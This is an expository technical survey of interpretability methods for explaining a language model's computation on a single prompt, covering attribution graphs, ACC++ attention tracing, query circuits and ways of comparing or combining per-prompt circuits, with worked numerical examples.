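The transfer test compares groups of prompts, so each of its circuits still comes from an average over a group. Several newer methods explain one prompt at a time by producing a graph whose nodes represent parts of the computation and whose edges represent the influence of one part on another.

### How an attribution graph explains one answer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced features instead of neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To get the features, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises active features,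 so only a few are active at a time. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives the replacement model. Its top choice for the next token matched the 18-layer model's on 50% of test prompts, all of them prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. That is too inaccurate to stand in for the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt:

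1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors.
2. Hold both at their recorded values in the replacement model.
3. At every layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder missed in the MLP output.

By construction, the local version gives exactly the same outputs as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

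Because attention and normalisation are fixed, each feature now has a linear effect on the input of every later feature. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is how active s is on this prompt and w is the weight of the connection. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. If two other edges contribute 0.5 and −0.3, the total is 1.4, and the target feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

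A graph contains nodes for active features, input tokens and possible output tokens, as well as error nodes, which carry the corrections from step 3. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what the unexplained part affects but not what causes it.

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues scale the absolute values of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. They then multiply these values along every path from a node to the output, sum over the paths to get the node's influence, and keep the most influential nodes. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The size of the pruned graph depends on the chosen cut-off. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph has 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 at a looser one.

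### Checking a graph by intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=" has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. A heatmap of patching effects, even for this prompt alone, would give one number per component and wouldn't show that these paths combine to produce the answer.

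These tests are fairly lenient, because the researchers usually change several features at once, try different ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew over further layers, so a single edge is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

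### Why frozen attention matters for indirect objects

Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes to explain the model's behavior. For one request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused.

Frozen attention is a bigger problem for IOI. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", which is the interesting step. They say that their case studies concentrate on prompts where attention isn't the crux, and that the graphs are essentially useless in many other cases.

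The IOI circuit works mostly by steering attention. An attribution graph for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" would probably connect the "Mary" token to the output "Mary" without explaining why the name movers attended to "Mary" and not to "John". The S-inhibition heads act by changing attention, so the graph would miss their main effect. This limitation applies to the 2025 method. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, cites later work that traces attention through interactions between features.

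### ACC++ traces each attention decision

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Franco and colleagues study these patterns with ACC++, a method that finds the signals that made a head attend where it did. It needs only one ordinary run of the model.

A head decides how much to attend from one token, d, to an earlier one, s, by computing a score from the residual streams at both. The singular value decomposition of the head's weights splits this score into a sum over pairs of directions:

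score(d, s) = Σ_k (x_d · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the two residual streams, u_k and v_k are the k-th pair of directions, and σ_k is the strength of that pair. Each residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score splits further into one contribution for each combination of component and direction. These combinations are the candidate signals.

For one attention decision, such as head 9.9 attending from the final "to" to "Mary", the procedure is:

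1. Split the residual stream at "to" into candidate signals.
2. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight on "Mary".
3. Remove the candidates from the highest estimate down, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the graph.
4. Do the same for the signals at the earlier tokens that compete for attention.
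5. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote these signals, and continue until no attention decisions remain.

Tracing begins with the components that directly affect the logit of the answer. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, step 2 also credits signals that lower the score of "John", which lets the graph include the S-inhibition heads.

The threshold is k / d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to and k is 2.5 for IOI. With 16 tokens it is 0.156, or 2.5 times an even share of attention. Suppose "Mary" has a score of 3.7 and the other 15 tokens have a score of 0, which gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.73. Removing a signal that contributes 1.5 lowers the weight to 0.38, and removing another that contributes 1.4 lowers it to 0.13. This is below the threshold, so the procedure stops and the graph gets two edges. It leaves out the remaining candidates,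 which contribute 0.8 in total. Franco and colleagues chose k by looking for a bend in the distribution of attention weights, and they note that lower values of k give larger graphs.

Corrupting one component at a time can miss OR gates. ACC++ removes signals cumulatively until the attention drops, so it would probably find both inputs to the gate.

On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the graphs average about 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for an earlier version of the method. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, so these counts must treat the same component at different tokens as separate nodes. Ablating or boosting the chosen signals changed IOI performance much more than doing the same to random signals, which is evidence that the smaller graphs contain signals the model uses.

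The graphs are harder to read in some models. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signal descriptions passed the automated check, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ also stops at MLP blocks, so if a block wrote the signal, the graph doesn't show what caused the block to write it. Attribution graphs do follow features through MLP blocks, but they take the attention as given.

### Query circuits and the problem of scoring one prompt

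In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) build circuits from the heads, MLP blocks and edges of the original model. For a single query and a fixed number of edges, they look for the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on that query as closely as possible. They score edges with EAP-IG, so each query must be paired with a corrupted prompt.

Ordinary faithfulness is a poor guide for a single prompt because there is no averaging across prompts to offset an unusual denominator. The table shows three of their examples, all multiple-choice marketing questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and each score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

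| Question | Full model | Corrupted question | Circuit | Ordinary faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

On question 2, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the real one. The circuit did worse than the model, yet its faithfulness is above 1. Wu and Barez therefore propose normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

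NDF = 1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

As before, m is the circuit's score, b the full model's, and b′ the score on the corrupted prompt. NDF is 1 for a perfect match and can't fall below 0, and it penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. It still depends on the gap between b and b′. The circuit for question 1 is off by 0.14, which gives an NDF of 0 because the gap is only 0.12. The same error on question 3, where the gap is 0.43, would give 0.67.

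Edge scores from a single query are also noisy. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits for single IOI queries recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for one circuit built from the whole dataset. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging dilutes edges that score highly only occasionally. This helps when the high scores are noise, but it also hides a route used by a minority of prompts, and the two cases look the same in the average.

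Their solution, which they call Best-of-N sampling, is to use paraphrases without averaging them. For each query they take nine paraphrases, score the edges and build a circuit separately for each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit with the highest NDF on the original query. On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's total, reached an average NDF of 0.6. Circuits found from the original query alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the edge scores over the ten versions was no better than using the original alone, perhaps because it gave less weight to edges that mattered only for that query.

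The method chooses a circuit using the same score that it then reports, so trying ten circuits makes it more likely that a poor one will match the model by coincidence. For IOI, the "paraphrases" are nine other prompts from the dataset, with different names. The circuit that best reproduces the answer to a prompt about Mary may come from a prompt about someone else, and it may not be the one the model used.

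Wu and Barez give evidence that the winning circuits did not win by chance alone. For one IOI query, 66 of 500 edges appeared in every circuit they compared, including one averaged over 1,000 queries, while random sets of 500 edges would share almost none. They also took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured a stereotypical gender, and removed gender-related features found through each prompt's best or worst circuit. Using the best circuits reduced bias by 0.81 logits, and using the worst reduced it by 0.23. This second result is more convincing because the size of the reduction played no part in choosing the circuits.

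### What each method shows on one prompt

The table compares the methods on a single IOI prompt in which Mary is the indirect object. The entry for attribution graphs is an expectation based on the "Aunt Sally" case.

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each head | A corrupted prompt | How much of the gap each head restores or removes | What the head carried, and from where |
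| Attribution graph | A trained transcoder | Features and tokens that raised the logit of "Mary" | Why attention went to "Mary", and whatever the error nodes contain |
| ACC++ | An attention threshold | Signals that made the name movers attend to "Mary" | Causes inside MLP blocks, and weaker signals |
| Query circuit | A corrupted prompt, paraphrases and a number of edges | A small set of edges that nearly reproduces the answer | What the edges carry, and whether the model depends on them |

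Transcoders are the most resource-intensive requirement for attribution graphs. *circuit-tracer*, an open library, computes and displays the graphs and runs interventions on them, but it requires a model with pre-trained transcoders.

Patching compares two prompts, so it cancels whatever they share. If both are sentences about one person giving something to another, patching the parts of the model that lead it to expect a name at all will have little effect. An attribution graph for one prompt should include those parts. But the graph shows only active features, and inactive ones can matter too. Ameisen and colleagues found inactive features that mattered by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". The known name suppressed features that would otherwise have led Haiku to say it couldn't answer. So finding what the model suppressed may still require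 a second prompt.

### How common is the route?

A graph for one prompt is like one row in the table of per-prompt effects. It can't show whether the same route appears on 90% of prompts or 2%. Published examples can't show this either, because researchers tend to choose prompts that give clear results.

Tracing randomly chosen prompts gives some idea of how much routes vary across prompts. If a route occurs on 20% of prompts, the chance that ten random graphs all miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If 30 random graphs all show the same route, other routes could still account for up to about 10% of prompts, at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that the researcher can tell whether two graphs show the same route, which is difficult when the graphs consist of very specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was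 active on all of them. Larger transcoders seemed to make the features even narrower.

Researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand, separately for each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. *ADAG* (2026) groups features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across a whole dataset of prompts about capitals and writes the descriptions automatically. With shared groups, two graphs can count as using the same route even if their individual features differ.

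### Combining graphs without averaging them again

The most direct way to combine graphs is to count how many contain each node or edge and keep those above some fraction, as Li and Subramani do with their per-prompt circuits. Suppose 70 of 100 graphs use one route and 30 use another. Each route has 20 edges of its own, and all the graphs share another 10. A threshold of one half keeps 30 edges and loses the minority route, while a threshold of one quarter keeps all 50, giving a combined graph that the model didn't use on any prompt. The counts are more informative, with 10 edges at 100%, 20 at 70% and 20 at 30%, but they don't show that the last two sets never occur together. The researcher should therefore keep the table of which edges appear in which graph.

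Franco and colleagues summarise each group with a representative graph, which avoids merging the graphs. A single representative for the whole set will show only the majority route, so it is better to cluster the graphs first and report each representative with the size of its group and its average distance from the group's other graphs.

Some methods pool scores instead. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces several phrasings of the same fact, gives each feature one score per phrasing, Φ(p), and combines the m scores with a power mean:

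pooled score = ((1/m) × Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average. *Circuit-Diff* uses ρ = ½, which it calls breadth, and ρ = 2, which it calls peak. If one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest, both have an average of 1. The steady feature has a breadth and peak of 1, while the selective one has a breadth of 0.25 and a peak of 2. Reporting both numbers distinguishes features that have the same average, and the same calculation would work on the absolute patching effects of heads. But *Circuit-Diff* discards any feature that moves in different directions on different phrasings. This removes a source of noise, but also every feature that behaves like the mixed head, which helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

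Averaging reappears most explicitly in what Ameisen and colleagues call global weights. The direct connection between two features has the same weight on every prompt. To estimate how much the connection matters in general, they multiply this weight by the source feature's average activation, counting the activation as zero whenever the target feature is inactive. They liken the result to an average of all attribution graphs. A source that activates at 5 in 2% of cases gets the same value as one that activates at 0.1 in all of them. The calculation also misses inhibition. If one feature always keeps another from activating, the two are never active together, so the connection gets a value of zero however strong it is.

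Another option is to leave the graphs separate and describe each with a few numbers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each step in a model's written reasoning, then trains a classifier on the graphs' structural features to predict whether each step is correct. This method uses many graphs without assuming that they share a route, but the classifier only links structure to errors and doesn't show what went wrong.

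Claims that attribution graphs share a core need a baseline for how much overlap to expect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) traced how a probe reaches its output on 100 prompts. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. The paper reports that the graphs differ at the periphery but share a core of features. These features were already known to predict the probe's output, so some overlap is expected.

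*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a useful baseline for comparing circuits. It studies models that rate text, and its circuits come from whole datasets instead of single prompts. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording the instructions had a Jaccard index of 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling did. For single-prompt graphs, the equivalent baseline is the overlap between graphs for prompts with the same wording but different names.
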